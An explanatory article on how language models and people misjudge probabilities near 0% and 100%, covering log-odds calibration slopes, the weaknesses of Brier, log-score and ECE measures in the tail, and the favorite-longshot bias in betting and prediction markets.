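# Systematic miscalibration of language models at extreme probabilities

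## Calibration near 0 and 1, and how it is measured

People now use large language models to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a patient with a headache has a brain tumour, that a borrower will default, or that a new virus will spread between humans. Many of the probabilities that matter are close to 0% or 100%, where small differences can have large practical consequences. A doctor might send home a patient with a 0.1% chance of a tumour but order a scan at 2%. Models can overstate the probability of rare events or treat them as almost impossible, and the usual methods of scoring probabilities are poor at revealing either error.

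Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies at every probability level, so that about 5% of the events given a 5% probability happen. It is a property of a set of forecasts, so one outcome can't show whether a single 1% forecast was calibrated. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

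Much of the research on language models concerns how confident a model should be in the answer it picks, but rare events require the probability of the event itself. Here, a rare-event question is a yes-or-no question whose true probability of a yes answer is above 0% and at most 5%. A real bank either fails or does not, once, so "true probability" means how often the event would happen across cases that match in everything relevant the forecaster could know. Researchers seldom have that number. They have it for dice, and they can estimate it in simulated worlds, such as those that *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replays a thousand times from the same starting state.

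### Three numbers that pass for a model's probability

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Anyone with access to the output layer can read these probabilities directly. To get a forecast, a researcher asks the model a yes-or-no question and reads the probability it assigns to "Yes".

A language model distributes probability over pieces of text, and several texts can describe the same event. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin, where "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" report the same result, so the split between them reflects wording. If a model puts 50% on heads in total and divides it evenly between the two wordings, a researcher who reads only the shorter one gets 25% for a fair coin. The problem is worse in the tail, because half a percent of probability on odd wordings hardly matters for a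 coin but is five times the probability of a 0.1% event.

A stated probability is the number the model writes in its answer, as in "about 2%". Users and other programs usually see only this number. It is easily confused with the token probabilities of its digits. If a model is asked for a percentage and puts 90% on the token "5", it is very likely to write 5%. The 90% is the probability of writing that token, not the probability of the event.

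Finally, a decision weight is the influence a probability has on a choice, which can differ from the probability the chooser would report. For example, a model might state that a gamble has a 1% chance of paying $100, and then pay $3 for it. If the model is risk-neutral, it is choosing as though the chance were 3%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a gap of a related kind. When its researchers asked a model to state how likely it was to choose a product, the resulting demand curve differed markedly from the one they recovered from the token probabilities behind its actual choices. (Those are probabilities of the model's own behaviour, so the finding does not carry straight over to events in the world.)

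More recent evidence suggests that probabilities are more consistent in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a hidden degree of belief for each case and tested whether it could predict answers they had held back. They also wrote instructions that ought to imply the same cut-off, such as acting above a threshold of 33%, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet at 2:1 odds. For the most capable models, the fitted belief ranked the held-back answers well, with a concordance index (the share of pairs put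 in the right order) between 0.8 and 0.95, and stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of it. Weaker models' decisions followed it only loosely. This is decent evidence that it is useful to describe a model as having a degree of belief, but consistency around a cut-off of 33% does not guarantee consistency at extremes such as 0.1%.

### Log odds and the slope

The difference between 1% and 0.1% is 0.9 percentage points, the same as between 50% and 50.9%, but the first difference is much larger in log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6, and 0.1% has −6.9. Near zero, each tenfold drop in probability lowers the log odds by about 2.3, and the scale has no lower or upper limit. The log odds of p and 1−p differ only in sign,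 so 99% has log odds of 4.6.

A simple description of systematic error is a straight line on this scale:

logit(stated) = a + b·logit(true)

With a = 0 and b = 1, the stated probability equals the true one. The slope b scales the distance from 50% in log odds. Suppose a = 0 and b = 0.6. An event with a true probability of 1% has log odds of −4.595. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −2.757, which converts back to a stated probability of 1/(1+e^2.757), or about 6%. For a true probability of 0.1%, the log odds change from −6.907 to −4.144, and the stated probability is about 1.6%. A slope above 1 moves stated probabilities away from 50% instead of toward it.

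| True probability | Stated, b = 0.6 | Stated, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 21% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.9% |

With b = 0.6, the relative error grows as the event gets rarer. It is sixfold at 1%, sixteenfold at 0.1% and fortyfold at 0.01%. The same modest slope can therefore be almost unnoticeable in the middle of the scale and still produce estimates in the tail that are wrong by more than an order of magnitude. The line is only a summary, and a model's errors need not follow it all the way down. For example, no straight line describes a model that never gives a probability below 1%.

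The intercept a multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same constant. If a forecaster multiplies all odds by six, a true 1% becomes 5.7%, nearly the same as under the slope of 0.6. The two differ elsewhere on the scale. Multiplying the odds by six turns a true 50% into 86% and a true 99% into 99.8%, whereas the slope of 0.6 would lower that 99% to 94%. Questions about rare events can therefore show that a model's forecasts are too high, but without questions about likely events too, they are weak evidence about whether the model shrinks everything towards 50% or leans towards "yes".

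Much of the literature fits this line in the other direction, with the truth on the left and the forecast on the right. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) does this for prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does it for simulated patients whose true risks the researchers know. In those papers, a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. If forecasts contain no random error, the two slopes are reciprocals, and a slope of 0.6 in the line above corresponds to 1.67 in theirs.

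The reversed slope indicates how often an event given a stated probability can be expected to occur. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Their reversed slope began at about 0.285. Ignoring a small intercept, this implies that cells they gave a 1% chance of being cancerous were cancerous about one time in five.

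*The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) distinguishes three uses of "overconfident" in psychology: overrating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and holding beliefs with too much precision. The word is also ambiguous in forecasting. A model that assigns 5% to an event with a 1% probability overestimates that probability, and some would call it overconfident that the event will happen. It is also underconfident, because it should be more certain that the event won't happen.

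The terms *compressed* and *over-extreme* avoid this. Probabilities are compressed when they are too close to 50%, so that rare events are overstated and near-certain ones understated (the slope b is below 1 in the line relating true to stated probabilities). They are over-extreme when they are too close to 0% or 100%, so that events called nearly impossible happen too often. A general lean towards "yes" or "no" is a shift, which the intercept measures.

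### What scoring rules register in the tail

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The negative base-2 logarithm gives a loss in bits, which is 3 if an event happens after a forecast of 1/8 and infinite if it happens after a forecast of 0%. Both are proper scoring rules, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines as rules under which no forecast has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually holds.

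Even someone who knows the true probability q loses something under either rule, because outcomes are random. For a forecast f the expected Brier score works out as (f−q)² + q(1−q), and only the first term depends on the forecast. Lee and colleagues use that term alone, the excess Brier score. Doing the same with the log score leaves

excess bits = q·log₂(q/f) + (1−q)·log₂((1−q)/(1−f))

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the truth, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

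Now let the true probability be 1% and compare some wrong answers.

| Stated for a 1% event | Excess Brier | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.052 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

Forecasting 5% for an event with a true probability of 1% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0016, the same amount as forecasting 54% for a fair coin. The excess log score is 0.036 bits for the rare event but under 0.005 bits for the coin. Lee and colleagues point out that if a rare event has a true probability of at most 5%, no forecast between 0% and 5% can have an excess Brier score above 0.0025. For the 1% event, a forecast of 0.01%, a hundredfold understatement, has an excess Brier score about one-sixteenth that of a 5% forecast, and lowering the forecast further to 0% barely changes the score. The log score ranks 0.01% as worse than 5%. The Brier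 score is therefore particularly weak at catching over-extreme probabilities in the tail, which are the dangerous ones for many purposes.

The log score's infinite penalty is a practical problem, so researchers commonly move extreme forecasts inwards before taking the logarithm. Lee and colleagues use limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. This is sensible, but it reduces the penalty for over-extreme forecasts. With a limit of 0.1%, a forecast of 0.01% or 0% for an event with a 1% probability scores only 0.020 bits worse on average than a forecast of 1%, and now looks better than a forecast of 5%. Anyone comparing compressed with over-extreme forecasts should check which limit was used.

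Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions further obscures performance at extreme probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better average, about 0.1.

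A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without the score of a constant forecast for comparison. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on prediction-market questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, while forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored about 0.216. For a set of events that happen 1% of the time, the constant forecast already scores 0.0099, so a model that scores 0.01 on that set has shown no skill, even though its score looks excellent.

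The other common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. The standard version uses bins of equal width, so with ten bins, all forecasts below 10% fall into one, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel. Suppose a model assigns 0.1% to 100,000 events that happen 2% of the time, and 6% to another 100,000 that happen 4.1% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency in the bin are both 3.05%, so the ECE is zero, even though the model underestimated the probability of the first group by a factor of 20.

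When errors all point the same way, ECE detects them, but its value can be small. A model that gives 1.6% to events with a true probability of 0.1% has an ECE of 0.015 on those questions, which most people would read as good calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on the scale of the probabilities among the measure's defects. *TCE* (2023) notes that a low value may therefore reflect either good calibration or merely small probabilities. Narrower bins near zero, or bins of equal width in log odds, reduce the cancelling of errors in opposite directions but leave fewer cases in each bin.

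Some studies exclude probabilities near 0 and 1. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* drops all trades priced below 5 or above 95 cents because the smallest possible price changes dominate the log-odds scale there. This is reasonable, since a move from 1 to 2 cents changes the log odds by 0.70, while a move from 50 to 51 cents changes them by 0.04. But applying a slope estimated from the remaining trades to a 1% event is extrapolation.

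One can also care too much about calibration. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. Yet the second set of forecasts is plainly more useful, and it has a better log score, with a total of about 4.6 bits against 8.1. Li and colleagues use a decomposition of the Brier score that separates calibration error from resolution, the ability to tell apart groups of events with different frequencies. A model can look well calibrated on rare events by giving all of them the same small probability.

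### How many cases a rare event needs

Any measure of calibration needs data, and rare events supply little of it. Suppose a model gives very low probabilities to n independent events and none of them happens. If each event has a true probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper 95% confidence bound. A hundred questions without an occurrence are therefore compatible with a true frequency of 3%. To support a claim that events of some class happen less than one time in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 questions about such events with no occurrence.

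Small counts can also make well-calibrated forecasts look too extreme. If a model states 1% for a hundred events and three happen, the observed frequency is three times the forecast. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or more about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model's forecasts are too extreme. Most public question sets have far fewer than a hundred such questions.

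These figures assume that outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of forecasting questions are often correlated. Paleka and colleagues note that a single event, such as an election or a pandemic, can settle many questions at once. A hundred questions about different banks failing in the same quarter may provide little more information than a handful, because in most quarters no banks fail and in a crisis many do.

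A tester who knows the true probabilities avoids much of this difficulty, because they can compare a stated 5% with a known 1% after one question, without waiting for the event. This is the main advantage of dice, formal problems and simulated worlds, but they are less realistic. Simulations can also miss rare events. An event with a true probability of 0.1% fails to appear in a thousand simulated runs more than a third of the time.

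### Grouping by truth and grouping by forecast

Researchers who know or can estimate the true probabilities can check for bias in two ways. They can average the forecasts for all events with a true probability of 1%, or they can measure how often events with a forecast of 1% happen. When forecasts are noisy, the two methods can indicate opposite biases.

Suppose a forecaster is given 1,000 events with a true probability of 1% and 1,000 with a true probability of 20%. The forecaster knows that every event has one of these two probabilities, but mistakes one for the other in a random 10% of each group.

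| Group of 1,000 cases | Frequency of the event | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| True probability 1% | 1% | 2.9% |
| True probability 20% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Forecast 1% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Forecast 20% | 18.1% | 20% |

If we group events by their true probability, the forecaster overstates rare events almost threefold, which looks like compression. If we group them by forecast instead, the events it gives a 1% chance happen almost three times as often as it predicts, which looks like over-extreme forecasting. The forecaster has no systematic bias, and its average forecast over the whole set is exactly right, so random error alone produces both patterns.

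Psychologists encountered this decades ago. Studies of how people revise opinions grouped judgments by the objective probability and found people too cautious, while studies of calibration grouped them by the judgment and found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing how they grouped the judgments. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs a true judgment.

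The same thing happens to the slopes. Let the true log odds vary across questions with a standard deviation of 2, and let the forecaster multiply them by b = 0.8 and add random error with a standard deviation of 1. Regressing the forecasts on the true log odds gives a slope of 0.8, which indicates that the forecasts are compressed. Regressing the true log odds on the forecasts would give 1.25 without the random error, but with it the slope is about 0.9, which indicates that the forecasts are over-extreme. Both descriptions are correct, but either one alone is incomplete.

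Noise also raises the average forecast near zero, because there is more room for error above a small probability than below it. Suppose a model's odds for a 1% event are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half. The errors balance on the log-odds scale, but the forecasts are about 9.2% and 0.1%, which average 4.6%. So when a study finds that forecasts for rare events average several times the true probability, the cause may be compression, a bias towards "yes", or noise alone. Medians or averages of log odds provide a partial check. Asking the same question many times helps only with error that varies between runs.

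The better grouping depends on the purpose. Grouping by forecast tells someone who reads "1%" in a model's answer how often events with that forecast happen. Grouping by true probability helps show how a model responds to rare events in general, or at what stage an error enters, provided that the analyst separates scatter from a systematic slope. Lee and colleagues select their rare-event questions by true probability before any model answers them, but they caution that a plot of forecasts sorted this way does not itself measure calibration.

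Grouping forecasts by what actually happened is worse, because it can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" whose forecasts are always far too high. Over all cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows the same problem with supermarket sales. If we look only at items that sold nothing on a given day, even a perfectly calibrated forecast will appear too high, since nobody predicts negative sales. A review of how models did only on disasters that occurred has the same flaw, and will favour whichever model gives disasters the highest probabilities.

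### Wrongly recorded outcomes

These measurements assume that the dataset records outcomes correctly. Question sets for language models contain errors caused by ambiguous wording, disputed resolutions and automatic checking. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one method that looks up outcomes with a search tool. An error rate of that size is a minor problem in the middle of the probability scale, but near 0 and 1 it can exceed the quantity being measured.

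If random errors flip a fraction η of recorded outcomes, an event with true probability p appears in the records with frequency η + (1−2η)p. When η is 1%, an event with a true probability of 0.1% is recorded about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% then appears too extreme by a factor of eleven, while a compressed forecaster who says 1.1% appears perfectly calibrated.

The log score magnifies the effect of recording errors. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of nearly impossible events a probability of 0.01%, and another gives each 1%. The first forecaster scores about 0.014 bits better on each event that is correctly recorded as not happening. If the dataset wrongly records one event as having happened, the first forecaster scores 6.6 bits worse on it, which cancels the gain from about 460 correct records.

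In an appendix, Paleka and colleagues work out how a forecaster could exploit this. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes extreme ones scarce, and that records flip at a constant rate η. A forecaster who always states the true probability has an expected log loss of ½ + η (in natural logarithms). Another forecaster states the true probability too, except that it never goes below some limit t or above 1−t. Its expected loss is ½ + η − t(1+2η) − ln(1−t), which is smallest at

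t* = 2η/(1+2η)

The best limit is about 2% for an error rate of 1%, and about 9% for an error rate of 5%. Under these assumptions the gain is small, less than 0.005 at a 5% error rate, but it is positive for any error rate between 0 and one half. When the records contain random flips, a proper scoring rule therefore rewards keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1 rather than reporting honest probabilities. The same arithmetic applies when a scoring rule is used as a training reward.

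Real mistakes are unlikely to be symmetric or equally common on every question, so the limits are only approximate. A checker might more often miss an obscure event that happened than record one that didn't, which would lower the recorded frequency. Either way, if one record in a hundred is wrong, the dataset cannot show whether a model's 0.1% should have been 0.5%, however many questions it contains.

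## Favorite-longshot bias and probability weighting in people

Psychologists and economists documented errors near 0% and 100% in people long before anyone studied them in language models. People overestimate how often rare dangers kill. When they choose between gambles, they act as though small probabilities were larger than stated. Bettors also pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, relative to how often each occurs, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias. These findings concern a belief, a choice and a price, and each can occur without the others, though many writers treat them as one. For example, someone who knows that a lottery ticket wins once in ten million draws may still buy one because they enjoy it.

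### Judgments of frequency

Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as heart disease. They also overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, relative to undramatic ones, such as diabetes, so the error depends on more than rarity. Swanson (2016), in *Estimating Probability Risk Preferences*, cites this study and later work as evidence of the same pattern in judgments of plane crashes and terrorist attacks.

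The participants did not know the true figures and were not betting, so these are errors of belief. But the study groups causes by their true frequency, so random error could produce part of the pattern.

### Decision weights

In choice experiments, researchers usually tell participants the probabilities. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people nevertheless replace each probability with a decision weight. One of their examples (retold by Swanson) is a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce four bullets to three, even though both changes lower the probability of death by the same amount, 1/6.

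In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described the weight of a gain with probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values bend the curve into an inverse S, which lies above the probability when p is small and below it when p is large. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance, p^γ is 0.0603 and (1−p)^γ is 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0541, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives a weight of about 5.5%.

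A person with this weight who valued money in proportion to its amount would pay about $5.50 for a 1% chance of $100. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that the value of a gain grows more slowly than its size, roughly as the amount to the power 0.88, which lowers the price to about $3.70. A researcher therefore can't infer a decision weight from a payment without assuming how the person values money.

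The theory overweights rare outcomes at the ends of the range, but not every rare outcome. The weight of a prize is w(the chance of that prize or a better one) minus w(the chance of a better one). If a gamble has a 1% chance of a middling prize and a 50% chance of something better, the middling prize gets a weight of w(0.51) − w(0.50), or about 0.5%, which is half its probability.

Prelec (1998) derived another weighting function from axioms about choice. Its one-parameter form is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With an illustrative γ of 0.65, its weights are similar to those of the 1992 formula over most of the range but diverge from them in the tail.

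| Probability of the gain | Weight, 1992 formula (γ = 0.61) | Weight, Prelec's form (γ = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

For a chance of one in a million, the 1992 formula gives 0.02% and Prelec's form gives 0.4%, almost twenty times as much. The 1992 experiments used no probability below 1%, so they don't show which is closer to how people weight such a small chance. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) write in *What are we weighting for?* that Tversky and Kahneman chose their formula because it fitted the data and offered no mechanism for it, which is another reason not to trust it far below 1%.

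A third formula in Swanson's survey, which Goldstein and Einhorn used in 1987, is a straight line in log odds. It has the same form as the line relating stated to true probabilities, with the decision weight in place of the stated probability. Someone who believes a 1% event has a 6% chance would therefore produce the same curve as someone who believes it has a 1% chance but weights it at 6%, and a researcher who has only their choices can't tell them apart.

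### Learning the odds from experience

When people learn odds by watching outcomes, they tend to underweight rare outcomes rather than overweight them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave some participants a description of two gambles and let others sample outcomes from each gamble for as long as they liked before making one real choice. People who read the description chose as though they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while people who sampled chose as though they gave them too little.

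Small samples account for much of the difference. The samplers typically stopped after about 15 draws, split between the two gambles. In seven draws, an outcome with a 10% probability fails to appear 48% of the time, and someone who has never seen it is likely to ignore it. Peters and colleagues give a more extreme case, an event with a true probability of 0.1% and a record of 100 observations. About 90% of such records contain no occurrence, which gives an estimate of zero. About 9% contain one occurrence, which gives an estimate of 1%, ten times too high. The average estimate across all records is still 0.1%, so the sampling is unbiased even though most observers underestimate the probability.

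Memory can add to the effect, because people who choose repeatedly rely on recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare event. Barron and Yechiam (2009) found that people could overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked for a number while giving it too little weight in their choices.

Peters and colleagues use their example to argue that overweighting can be sensible. Someone who has watched for an event and not seen it should allow for how short the record is. Laplace's rule of succession, for instance, adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the data. After 100 observations without the event, it gives a probability of 1/102, nearly ten times the true 0.1%. People who correct for a short record in this way therefore overweight the event, whereas relying on the observed frequency alone would lead them to underweight it.

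### Prices at racetracks and in prediction markets

Griffith (1949) found the favorite-longshot bias in the odds at American racetracks, and Thaler and Ziemba (1988) reviewed later evidence. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) examined more than six million starts in US horse races and found that bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favorite in every race lost about 5.5%.

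Prices on prediction markets are easier to compare with probabilities, because a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed 313,972 prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. About two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90. Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. A buyer of 5-cent contracts loses 60% before fees if 2% of them win instead of 5%. The same three-point error on 95-cent contracts, which then win 98% of the time, earns the buyer only about 3%. Every trade enters the data twice, as a purchase of "yes" and as a purchase of "no", so the results at the two ends are not independent evidence. The bias appeared in every year, but it was weaker in 2025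 than in 2024.

The results are less clear for Polymarket, a larger market. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades made there from November 2022 to March 2026. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. For example, the 2024 presidential election was one event with a separate market for each candidate. The average return on cheap contracts is positive under some averaging methods and negative under others.

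| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshot returns were worse in events with many markets and in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The −19.3% figure is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. In politics and cryptocurrency markets, longshots lost money and favorites made money under both of the study's main methods, weighting by market and weighting by dollar. In sports, the estimated longshot returns were positive under both methods, but neither estimate differed clearly from zero.

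Average returns can be negative even when contracts win more often than their prices imply. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each market equally, contracts below 10 cents lost 6.3%, yet they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This is possible because a return divides the error by the price. Suppose 1-cent contracts in one market never win, and 8-cent contracts in another win 10% of the time. The average error is half a percentage point in the buyers' favour, but the average return is −37.5%. Studies of betting returns therefore put most weight on the cheapest contracts, which makes them sensitive to the tail but hard to compare with ordinary measures of calibration.

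Some evidence suggests that favorites can be overpriced, the opposite of the usual bias. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 points two days ahead, but this error later disappeared. In a separate month of data, betting against these favorites in the last 12 hours returned 51% after fees, but this estimate comes from only 184 trades and has a confidence interval of 2% to 103%. The study is small and includes no favorites priced above 95 cents, so it does not show that 99-cent contracts are overpriced.

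In *What to make of Michigan* (August 2026), the election forecaster Nate Silver claimed that the traditional bias towards longshots may have reversed, because people treat prediction markets as oracles and the prices then reinforce themselves. Before the state's Democratic Senate primary, he had argued that a 2% or 3% chance for Haley Stevens was too low, given how badly polls of such races can miss. She trailed by only 1.4 points with more than 95% of the vote counted. His argument about that one price is reasonable, but he offers no set of prices and outcomes to support the general claim.

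Upsets later that year seemed to fit the claim that favorites lose too often, but a list of upsets can't show this because it leaves out the favorites who won. Similarly, a list of disasters can't show who forecast disasters well. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that Polymarket and Kalshi gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which she lost by less than half a point. Kalshi's founders fairly pointed out that 5% is not 0%. Forster (2026) reported in *Nate Silver Reveals 'Insane' Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* that Polymarket's favorite for president of Brazil lost in October after trading at about 80% on election day.

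Success rates can mislead in the other direction. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) reports that, by each platform's count, 98% of market favorites on Kalshi and Polymarket won in the November midterms. If those favorites cost 98 cents on average, this is perfect calibration. If they cost 99.5 cents, they lost four times as often as their prices implied. Current evidence suggests that the favorite-longshot bias persists in much of Kalshi and Polymarket, with real exceptions. Silver's proposed reversal of the bias is still a hypothesis.

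### Rival explanations of the bias

The oldest explanation is that bettors like risk. They know that a longshot is a bad bet on average but accept the worse return for the chance of a large win. In that case, the odds imply too high a probability for the longshot even though bettors judge its chances correctly. Another explanation is that bettors care about expected profit but misperceive small probabilities, treating a 1% chance as though it were larger. Data from simple bets on the winner cannot distinguish the two explanations, because either can fit any set of odds.

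Snowberg and Wolfers tested love of risk against misperception of probabilities using compound bets, such as the exacta, in which a bettor must name the first two horses in order. Suppose horse A has a 10% chance of winning, and horse B has a 10% chance of coming second if A wins. A bettor who knows the odds and likes risk treats this exacta like any other bet with a 1% chance of winning. A bettor who misperceives probabilities distorts each 10% and then multiplies. For illustration, the 1992 curve turns each 10% into 18.6%, which gives a product of 3.5%, whereas it turns a simple 1% chance into 5.5%. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misperception predicted the prices of compound bets better than love of risk did. Their test doesn't show whether bettors believed the wrong probability or knew the right one and gave it too much weight.

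Market structure can also distort prices without any error in average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders differ in their beliefs and stake all their money. In that model, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a 5-cent contract could reflect an average belief of 0.25% or of nearly 10%. Fees, the cost of tying up money until a contract pays, and gaps between buying and selling prices also affect prices. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) showed that the balance of private information and noise among bettors can determine the size and direction of the bias.

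The Polymarket data count against the simplest structural explanations. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers lost money on longshots whether they posted their own offers or accepted existing ones. Losses also occurred in markets with no reported fees, in events where sellers needed less cash, and at every level of trading experience. Buyers who had bought the most longshots in the past earned about the same return on them as other buyers, so the bias does not come from a stable group of especially bad gamblers.

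Bürgi and colleagues tried to reproduce the Kalshi returns with a model in which traders disagree and the average belief about an event with true probability p is

p + β(0.5 − p)

The model fitted well only with β between about 0.06 and 0.12. With beliefs that were right on average (β = 0), it predicted that the traders who post offers would profit most on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on them. A β of 0.09 implies an average belief of 5.4% for a 1% event. But β may also reflect traders' taste for risk, because the model assumes they care only about expected profit. The formula also breaks down for rarer events, since it gives an average belief of 4.5% for an event that never happens. And because the model gives beliefs the same spread for every event, nearly a third of its traders would assign a negative probability to a 1% event. The result supports some pull towards 50%,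 but provides little evidence about the size of that pull at 0.1%.

Such a pull need not be irrational. A person with noisy evidence does well to combine it with a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the evidence. In log odds, a simple version is

estimate = prior + k·(evidence − prior)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the evidence is noisier. With a prior of 50%, k acts like the slope b, and a k of 0.6 again turns 1% into 6%. With a prior of 2% and the same k, evidence that points to 1% yields an estimate of 1.3%. (The Bayesian Sampler, a psychological model, applies a related adjustment to a handful of cases drawn from memory.) Peters and colleagues make a similar argument about distributions. If an experimenter describes outcomes with a bell curve and a cautious participant assumes one twice as wide, an outcome beyond the experimenter's 1% point has a 12%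 chance in the participant's eyes. The participant may have good reason for this, such as doubt about the experimenter's honesty or their own grasp of the rules.

However, noise and a sensible prior are not enough to explain the favorite-longshot bias. Betting studies group events by price, and random error in prices makes events priced at 1 cent happen more than 1% of the time, which is the reverse of the bias. Adding a prior that suits the events restores calibration but does not produce the bias. Longshots become overpriced only if the prior is too high for the events on offer, such as a default of 50% in a market full of unlikely outcomes.

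### What each explanation predicts for a language model

A language model that writes "2%" is not placing a bet, so if love of risk caused the human bias, the model's stated probabilities should be free of it. Any similar tendency would appear only when the model chose between gambles. The same applies to pure decision weighting, which researchers have looked for by fitting weighting curves to models' choices.

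Explanations based on market structure predict no bias in the model's own judgment, because the model pays no fees and ties up no capital. A model that repeats a market price would still reproduce the market's error. On Kalshi, the lowest price is 1 cent, so no price can represent a probability of 0.01%.

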